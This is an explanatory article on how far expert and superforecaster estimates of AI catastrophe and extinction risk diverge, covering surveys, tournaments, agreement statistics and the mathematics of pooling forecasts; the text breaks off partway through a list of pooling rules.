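# When expert forecasts of AI risk barely agree: whether to pool them, weight them by track record, or treat the spread as deep uncertainty

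## What it means for expert forecasts not to agree

An AI risk forecast is the probability that someone assigns to a disaster caused by AI, such as human extinction before 2100. Researchers collect these forecasts mainly by surveying people who work on AI and by running forecasting tournaments, in which participants answer a fixed set of questions, debate them and revise their answers. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases and have to rely on the judgment of informed people more than they would for floods or car accidents.

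That judgment varies widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers it effectively zero. Discussion has done little to close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which domain experts (people who study the subject of the forecast) spent four months exchanging arguments with superforecasters (generalists whose past forecasts proved accurate). Neither group changed the other's views much.

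Suppose two respected forecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at 10% and 0.1%. A government is considering a safety programme that would cost $800 billion and remove one-hundredth of the risk, whatever its size. With eight billion people alive, the higher forecast implies that the programme would save 8 million lives on average, at $100,000 each. The lower forecast implies 80,000 lives, at $10 million each. Few treasuries would treat those two prices alike, but both forecasts are about the same event, and the government has to make a single decision.

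### Probability, odds and scores

Anyone can check probabilities for recurring events against frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Human extinction happens at most once, so a probability for it expresses a degree of belief, roughly the price at which the forecaster would consider a bet on it fair. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) caution that the probabilities from their Delphi study summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

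Odds express a forecast as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999, and 99% to odds of 99 to 1. Near 0% and 100%, a small difference in percentage points can be a large difference in odds. From 0.1% to 1%, and from 99% to 99.9%, the probability rises by less than one point, but the odds rise about tenfold. Logarithms make these differences easier to see. On a base-10 scale, 10% becomes −1, 1% becomes −2 and 0.1% becomes −3, so each whole step is a factor of ten. Some experts give a forecast of exactly zero, which is a problem because this scale cannot represent it.

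The format of a question can also change the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of improbable events.

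Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. The two common rules are the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the extinction in the example came about, and someone survived to do the sums, the forecasters at 10% and at 0.1% would score as follows:

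- Brier: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, against (0.001 − 1)² = 0.998
- Log: −ln 0.10 = 2.30, against −ln 0.001 = 6.91

Under both the Brier score and the log score, a forecaster expects the smallest penalty when she states the probability she believes. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalise a low forecast when a rare event happens. The Brier score never exceeds 1, and a hundredfold difference in forecasts adds less than a fifth of a point to the more sceptical forecaster's penalty. The log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who had said zero would receive an infinite penalty.

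If the century passes safely, the 10% and 0.1% forecasts both score well, with Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.000001 and log scores of 0.105 and 0.001 (lower is better). A safe century is only about 1.11 times as probable on the lower forecast as on the higher one (0.999 divided by 0.9), so even observing one would barely help someone choose between them. Any track record that bears on AI risk therefore has to come from other questions.

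### Three outcomes

Surveys and tournaments do not all ask about the same disaster. Three outcomes recur.

- **Catastrophe** is the death of more than 10% of people within five years. With today's population that means some 800 million deaths.
- **Extinction**, as tournament organisers define it, means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.
- **Existential catastrophe** is extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

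Karger and colleagues report a tournament with questions about catastrophe and extinction. Grace and her co-authors asked about something close to existential catastrophe: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

Every extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so a coherent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability. Catastrophe and existential catastrophe have no such fixed order, because either can happen without the other. A war might kill a billion people but leave the rest able to rebuild, and AI systems might take permanent control of a humanity that goes on living in comfort. Definitions differ on whether the second case counts as an existential catastrophe. A follow-up study by the tournament's organisers counted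 only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a tiny population or a tiny world economy. That excludes the comfortable but powerless future that worries some of the most concerned researchers.

The same word can also cover very different amounts of harm. Saeri and colleagues call an outcome "catastrophic" if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, whereas the tournament's threshold is about 800 times as many deaths. They warn that this difference makes the two sets of probabilities hard to compare. The time frames differ too, since the tournament asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100, while the wording that Kauk reproduces has no end date.

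Forecasts of AI risk may contradict each other in ways that no single forecaster would accept. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from published aggregate forecasts in which a narrower outcome has a higher probability than the broader outcome that contains it. Some of the aggregates in the post differ by more than a factor of ten.

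Common definitions would remove part of the disagreement but not all of it, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

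### Measuring agreement on one question

The simplest test of agreement is whether the forecasters' stated ranges overlap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asks experts to forecast quantities, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, by giving a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Each expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the true value lies between the outer two figures. If one expert's range ends below where another's begins, each considers the other's median forecast unlikely.

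A range around a probability is harder to interpret, because the probability already expresses uncertainty about the event, but it is still informative. It usually indicates how far the forecaster thinks her estimate might be off. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a check on experts who estimated how much an AI system would help ransomware attackers. The check correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of that expert's estimates from the group's. Where the correlation is high, the experts who differ most from the group at least tend to be less sure of their estimates. Narrow ranges that are far apart are a worse sign, since most of the experts who gave them must be overconfident.

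A second measure, which needs only one number from each person, is the range of the middle 90% of answers, leaving out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. For the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, Kauk gives a range of 0% to 70%. This measure is easy to understand, and a few extreme answers cannot distort it. But because it uses a percentage scale, a reader cannot tell whether the people near the bottom said 1% or one in a million, answers that differ by a factor of 10,000.

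A narrow spread doesn't prove that forecasts are accurate. When Kauk asked 241 large language models the same question, the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks these are unlikely to be independent judgments and suggests that the models reproduce an average of what people have written.

### Agreement across several questions

Statisticians have a coefficient for agreement among people who rate the same list of items: the intraclass correlation. Suppose several forecasters each give a probability for every risk on a list. Their answers vary because some risks are greater than others, because some forecasters give higher numbers across the board, and because of a remainder that neither of these explains. Write V for the variance from each source. The coefficient comes in two forms:

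- Absolute agreement = V(risks) ÷ [V(risks) + V(forecasters) + V(remainder)]
- Consistency = V(risks) ÷ [V(risks) + V(remainder)]

Absolute agreement is high only if forecasters give the same numbers. Consistency ignores differences in their overall levels, so it can be perfect even when one person's figures are always higher than another's by the same amount. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, recommends using absolute agreement for continuous scales when the actual values matter, not just their ranking.

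*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an absolute agreement of 0.269 among three experts who rated AI responses in a mental-health safety test. About 27% of the variance in their ratings came from real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement among the raters and measurement error.

The two forms can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts. The table below shows an invented example in which three forecasters judge three risks. It gives the base-10 logarithm of each probability, with the probability in brackets.

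| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | −1 (10%) | −2 (1%) | −3 (0.1%) | −2 |
| Risk 2 | −1.3 (5%) | −2.3 (0.5%) | −3.3 (0.05%) | −2.3 |
| Risk 3 | −1.6 (2.5%) | −2.6 (0.25%) | −3.6 (0.025%) | −2.6 |
| Mean | −1.3 | −2.3 | −3.3 | −2.3 |

The means for the three risks (−2, −2.3 and −2.6) have a variance of 0.09. The means for the three forecasters (−1.3, −2.3 and −3.3) have a variance of 1. No variance is left over, because each of B's figures is exactly one step below A's, and each of C's is exactly one step below B's. Absolute agreement is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 1 + 0), or about 0.08. Consistency is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0), or 1.0.

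So forecasters can rank risks identically even when their agreement on levels is near zero. All three forecasters think Risk 1 is the greatest and about four times as probable as Risk 3. They would disagree about how much to spend on the three risks together but might agree completely on which to tackle first.

The coefficient also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the forecasters, such as the scale. In the example, using raw probabilities instead of their logarithms lowers consistency from 1.0 to about 0.11 and absolute agreement to about 0.04 for the same forecasts. A's figures differ from one another by several percentage points and C's by a fraction of one point, so the three forecasters' figures no longer move in parallel on the raw scale.

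Agreement also depends on the list of questions. If each forecaster in the example placed the three risks a full factor of ten apart, and the forecasters stayed as far from one another as before, absolute agreement would rise from 0.08 to 0.5. The coefficient falls when the items on a list are much alike. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored the same 57 interactions twice for risk level and gave the same score 88% of the time, yet the coefficient was only 0.16, as one would expect if nearly all the interactions carried similar risk. Estimates can even fall below zero in small samples when the items differ little compared with the raters' disagreement. Two experts who graded medical analyses in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had a coefficient of −0.15.

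The agreement coefficient is undefined, rather than zero, for a single question such as "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" The numerator of both formulas is the variance between risks, which requires at least two risks. For a single question, one can still report the range, the standard deviation or the ratio between high and low answers.

### Whether anyone has measured it for AI risk

An agreement coefficient could be calculated for a set of AI risk questions, but no published study appears to report one for human experts' probabilities of catastrophe. The nearest figures measure other things. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in their panel's forecasts to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to the uncertainty each forecaster expresses. That split does not show how far forecasters give the same answers across a list of risks, and the questions concern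 AI progress and adoption. Kauk reports an intraclass correlation of 0.54 for a single run, but it measures how well repeated runs of the language models reproduce one another's estimates.

Saeri and colleagues defined agreement by a threshold rather than a coefficient. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, they required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They set no threshold for the probabilities of harm because they considered such cut-offs unsuitable for continuous distributions. Instead, they wrote that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

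"Near-zero agreement" about AI risk is therefore a description of forecasts that barely overlap, not a measured statistic. Someone could probably calculate an agreement coefficient from the tournament's data, because the same people answered questions about several risks, but the result would depend on which risks were included. If most forecasters rated asteroid strikes far below AI, a list of risks ranging from asteroids to AI would produce a higher coefficient than a list of AI scenarios alone, even though the forecasters disagreed just as much about AI.

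A decision-maker who faces forecasts this far apart can take one of three positions:

- **Pool the forecasts.** Combine them into one probability by a fixed rule, on the ground, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* takes from research in other fields, that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate.
- **Weight them by track record.** Give more influence to people whose earlier forecasts came true, a policy that researchers can begin to test now that, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes.
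- **Refuse a single number.** Treat the spread as deep uncertainty, a state in which the parties cannot agree on a model of the world or on the probabilities to put into it, and use the forecasts as Sarma and colleagues advise, to pick out scenarios that deserve preparation.

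## How far apart AI risk forecasts are

The best-known figures for AI risk come from a large survey of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament, a standing panel of forecasters and a Delphi study. Their organisers asked different people about different outcomes over different periods, which explains some of the difference between the medians. But much of the disagreement is between people in the same group, and a median doesn't show it.

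### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey conducted in autumn 2023, and its journal version appeared in 2025. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. Each respondent saw only a random part of the survey, to keep it short.

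The survey asked 1,321 respondents how likely human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was, with no time limit. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and Kauk calculated that the middle 90% fell between 0% and 70%.

The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Half of all respondents said 5% or less, which contributes at most 2.5 points to the mean. For the mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The 5% and 16% figures summarize the same answers, and a reader who saw only one of them would not guess how lopsided those answers are.

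Researchers who did not take the survey may also think differently from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many others declined for the same reason and mostly think the risk is small, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

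Grace and her colleagues point out that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey of this size. An earlier analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations tend to get about 10%. A sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal. In the most extreme case, if everyone who did not respond would have answered zero, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 2.4% instead of 16.2%. Nobody thinks this happened, but the response rate alone cannot rule it out. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also seem to have given higher numbers. Studying the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

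### How much the wording matters

Grace and her colleagues used three versions of the extinction question and assigned each respondent at most one of them at random.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
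| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The second row has higher figures than the first, but it should have lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups from the same population should not differ in this direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same reversal, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Naming a particular cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

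A more general question, which 2,704 people answered, drew fewer high estimates. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist and divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for that worst category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and just one respondent in ten gave it 25% or more. The estimates should have been higher, because the category is at least as broad as extinction and the assumption removes the possibility that such AI never arrives. Having to leave room for the other outcomes seems to have lowered the highest answers.

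The largest framing effect in the survey is a 69-year gap between forecasts for two similar milestones. The researchers defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They defined "full automation of labor" as the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date for that was 2116. The two dates ought to be close together because an occupation consists of tasks.

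Grace and her colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. The format of the question also affected the forecasts. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year, and 34 years away among those who were given a year and asked for the probability.

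These effects are a good reason not to put much weight on the exact value of any average, but they explain little of the disagreement between individuals. The mean for the worst outcomes ranged from 9% to 19% depending on the wording, while 1,321 people who read the same sentence gave answers from 0% to 100%. Some of them may have understood "disempowerment" differently, but that can hardly explain the whole range.

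Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also moved earlier without much effect on the risk estimates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, and the equivalent date for full automation moved 48 years closer. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose by half a percentage point. There was clearly no large shift in the risk estimates, though a modest one could have gone unnoticed because only 149 people answered that question in 2022.

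### Later surveys of researchers

More recent surveys have mostly asked about attitudes. University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). About 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are roughly equal and 9% that the risks are greater.

That result is consistent with the survey by Grace and her colleagues, even though it may suggest less worry. In their survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. People can expect AI to do more good than harm and also consider a disaster quite possible, so a question about the overall balance does not measure how likely they think the worst case is.

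More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, about 35% of the respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* thought that slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, and about 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the earlier question was about AI progress in general and did not offer a halt, so the size of any shift is unclear. Favouring a slowdown also does not imply a particular probability of disaster, since a person might favour one whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

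AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that the results should be out soon, but they do not appear to have been published.

Forecasts also depend heavily on who takes part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers people who volunteered forecasts of AI progress, whom it loosely describes as "junior AI professionals". Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Only 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 10% or more on a very similar question. The volunteers also expected such AI much sooner, half of them by 2030.

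### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe, was smaller and much more demanding. It ran from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts came from various fields that bear on existential risk, as *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, so only some specialised in AI.

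Participants made forecasts in four stages and could revise them along the way. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the written reasoning of another. By the end, everyone had had the opportunity to hear the other side's case, a chance survey respondents rarely get.

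The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for questions that resolve within a few years, but not for extinction by 2100, because no one can wait for the answer and no one could collect a prize if it happened. The organisers therefore also asked participants to predict what the others would forecast and rewarded those who came close, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to take a distant question seriously, but it directly rewards knowledge of other people's opinions.

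The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The experts' median was about eight times as high for extinction and between five and six times as high for catastrophe. The groups differed mostly on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and less on how bad one would be. If each pair of medians came from one person, the superforecaster would think that about 18% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, and the expert 25%.

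Participants stopped updating all these forecasts on 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The two groups made them after long discussion, but either group might answer differently today.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, later brought together 22 people it chose because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned side put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. The gap is a good measure of the distance between the two camps but a poor measure of the spread among experts in general, because the institute did not invite people in the middle.

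### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, the same people answer new questions roughly every six weeks. They include AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The superforecasters mostly qualified through their accuracy in earlier tournaments on geopolitics. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, which suggests that participants take the work seriously.

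The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

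| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 in the period to 2030 and by five over the longer periods. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

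A fivefold difference is nearly as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe. Two people who agreed on how dangerous each scenario would be could therefore differ by about that much if one was confident of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. The panel's figures don't establish whether disagreement about speed actually caused the gap in the tournament.

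The panel's rapid-progress figure of 10% is below the tournament's 12%, but this also doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two exercises recruited different experts. Both exercises' figures are medians, with individual experts on either side. Disagreement between forecasters made up about half of the variation in the panel's first three waves, and there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement about catastrophe.

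### Harm within five years

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues has a shorter horizon and a much lower threshold for disaster. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, including fraud, false information, weapons and the concentration of power. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covers a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage that can't be priced, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

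On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and 16.6% to competition between developers or states. With practical safety measures in place, their average forecasts were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

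Adding these figures would not give the total risk, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The chance that at least one of the 18 risks would become catastrophic would be 85% or more if they were independent, but it might be little higher than 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk, if they were largely different descriptions of the same few events.

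Even that lower figure is hard to reconcile with the panel's forecasts. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it does happen, comes by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The panel's event should be much more probable than the Delphi study's, because it can come from any kind of AI failure and needs only 50 deaths rather than a million. Yet the Delphi experts gave more than 21% to a single category of risk.

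Differences in method explain some of this mismatch. The Delphi scale counts political and social damage that the panel's question leaves out. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few high answers can pull well above the median, as they did in the survey of AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and that small changes to them could move individual risks above or below 10%. Even so, a government would get a very different picture of the next five years depending on which group it consulted.

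The confidence intervals in the Delphi study show how precisely it measured the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed. They would shrink if more experts took part, however much those experts disagreed. The figure of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If 100 experts had rated this risk, an interval of that width would correspond to a standard deviation of about 24 points between their estimates, similar to the spread in the survey of AI researchers. The experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, where there are few past cases from which to estimate a base rate (how often such an event normally happens).

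### Where forecasters agree

Experts and superforecasters are much closer on less extreme outcomes, and superforecasters are sometimes the more worried group. Their median probability for the major harm event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Panel members most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

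Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not settle the question, because the models had already been released.

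The table compares the two groups in odds.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 3% | 0.38% | Experts 8.1 times higher |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 12% | 2.13% | Experts 6.3 times higher |
| Major AI harm event by 2050 (2026 panel) | 62% | 70% | Superforecasters 1.4 times higher |
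| Government restricts a release by 2030 (2026 panel) | 50% | 50% | Equal |

The rows come from different people in different years, and some of the convergence may be due to four years of visible AI progress. The pattern still suggests that superforecasters mainly doubt that serious harm would lead to mass death. They do not seem to doubt that AI will be powerful. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the panel's previous wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

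AI researchers do agree on some things. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and more than 80% thought it likely that advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. People can hold both views even if their estimates of extinction risk are far apart.

However, matching medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. A group's median is 50% whether everyone says 50% or the forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The median expert gave a government restriction a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those dates show how unsure a typical expert is about the timing, but the experts could still differ from one another by decades.

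### The gap between groups and the spread within them

AI researchers differ among themselves much more than worried experts differ from sceptical superforecasters, the two camps that public debate often focuses on. In the tournament, the experts' median odds of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters', and the gap remained after four months of argument. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the odds at 70%, the top of the middle 90% of answers, were 44 times the odds at the median of 5%. That comparison leaves out the lower half of the answers, which extends down to zero.

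By a rough calculation, a forecaster's group might explain little of the variation in forecasts. Suppose two groups of equal size have means ten percentage points apart, about the gap between the tournament's medians for catastrophe, and the standard deviation within each group is 23 points, the same as among the AI researchers. The variance between the groups is then 5², or 25, and the variance within them is 23², or 529, so group membership accounts for less than 5% of the total.

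The share would be larger if superforecasters cluster near zero, or if the calculation used logarithms. But the group would be the main source of disagreement only if the spread among AI researchers were very different. A minister who consulted one randomly chosen AI researcher could easily hear 1% or 40%. Replacing that researcher with another could change the advice more than replacing the whole expert group with superforecasters.

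## The case for pooling the forecasts anyway

Pooling spares a decision-maker the risk of relying on one expert picked at random. The best statistical argument for it is that the error of the average forecast is never larger than the expected error of a randomly chosen forecaster. A short piece of algebra proves this however far apart the forecasts are, without assuming anything about which forecasters know more.

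The calculations below use the two forecasts from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned side's 20% and the sceptical side's 0.12%, and treat each as one person's forecast.

### The average against a randomly chosen forecaster

Write p for a forecaster's probability, m for the mean of all the forecasts, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each forecaster's error has two parts:

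p − y = (p − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)². The next step is to average this over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and rearranging the rest gives

(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

The left side is the squared error of the crowd's mean. The right side is the average squared error of the crowd's members minus the variance of their forecasts, which writers on the subject call diversity. A variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. Machine-learning researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits it to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.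 *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022), a post on a philosophy blog, applies it to whole sets of estimates to argue for taking the arithmetic mean.

The two forecasts of AI catastrophe give these figures:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the 20% forecast | 0.0400 | 0.6400 |
| Squared error of the 0.12% forecast | 0.0000 | 0.9976 |
| Average of the two errors | 0.0200 | 0.8188 |
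| Diversity | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Squared error of the mean (10.06%) | 0.0101 | 0.8089 |

Averaging the forecasts lowers the expected penalty by 0.0099 whether or not the catastrophe happens. That is half of the expected penalty if the century passes safely, and about 1% of it if the catastrophe happens.

The mean still scores worse than one of the two forecasters in each column. This is unavoidable because the outcome is 0 or 1 and every forecast lies between them, so at least one forecaster is always as close to the outcome as the mean is, or closer. All the errors on a single yes-or-no event point the same way, so a common explanation of the wisdom of crowds, that errors in opposite directions cancel, doesn't apply. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome, the mean's error would equal the average error and pooling would gain nothing. The gain comes from squaring the distance,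 which makes one large error count more than two errors half its size.

Errors can cancel if they are measured against the probability that a perfectly informed forecaster would give. If that probability were 5%, 0.05 would replace y in the identity, and the mean forecast's squared error would be 0.0026, compared with an average of 0.0124 for the two individual forecasts. But nobody can observe this probability or check whether the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of it.

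Economic forecasts show how large the benefit tends to be. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined 8,650 sets of predictions from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict output, prices and other indicators. The mean beat most of the economists in 66.8% of cases and all of them in 1.7%. In one case, 85% of the 39 participants did better than the mean. Four wildly wrong estimates had raised the average individual error, so the mean's error could be smaller than that average but still larger than most participants' errors.

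*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) reports results for a larger set of 15,455 forecasts from the same survey. The mean forecast missed the true value by about 20%, compared with about 22% for a randomly chosen economist and 15% for the best one in each contest. Pooling therefore gave a modest benefit. A minister who pools avoids relying on the worst advisers, but can't expect to do as well as someone who could identify the best adviser in advance.

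### Disagreement does not make the average accurate

The enormous spread of AI forecasts isn't in itself good news for the crowd's accuracy. Although the identity subtracts diversity, changing a forecast to increase diversity also changes the average individual error. Suppose the concerned forecaster says 80% instead of 20%, and no catastrophe happens. Diversity rises from 0.0099 to 0.16, but the average individual error rises from 0.02 to 0.32. The squared error of the mean therefore grows about sixteenfold, from 0.010 to 0.160.

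In practice, averages tend to be less accurate when the estimates are more spread out. For forecasts of US gross domestic product, Reia and Fontanari found a rank correlation between the spread of the estimates and the error of the mean of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for a year ahead. But Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, found no significant link when people estimated the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book.

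Pooling also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters give 10% and the right figure is 1%, diversity is zero and the mean is as wrong as they are. To see how much this matters, Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose estimates scattered evenly around the truth. The simulated crowd beat most of its members 99.8% of the time, far more often than the real crowd did. In 85% of the real cases, the mean was further from the truth than evenly scattered estimates would plausibly explain. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so they may well share errors too.

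### Three pooling rules

The identity supports only averaging by the arithmetic mean and scoring by squared error. Other rules are common, and they give very different answers on AI risk.

- **The linear pool** is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. With equal weights, 20% and 0.12% give 10.1%.
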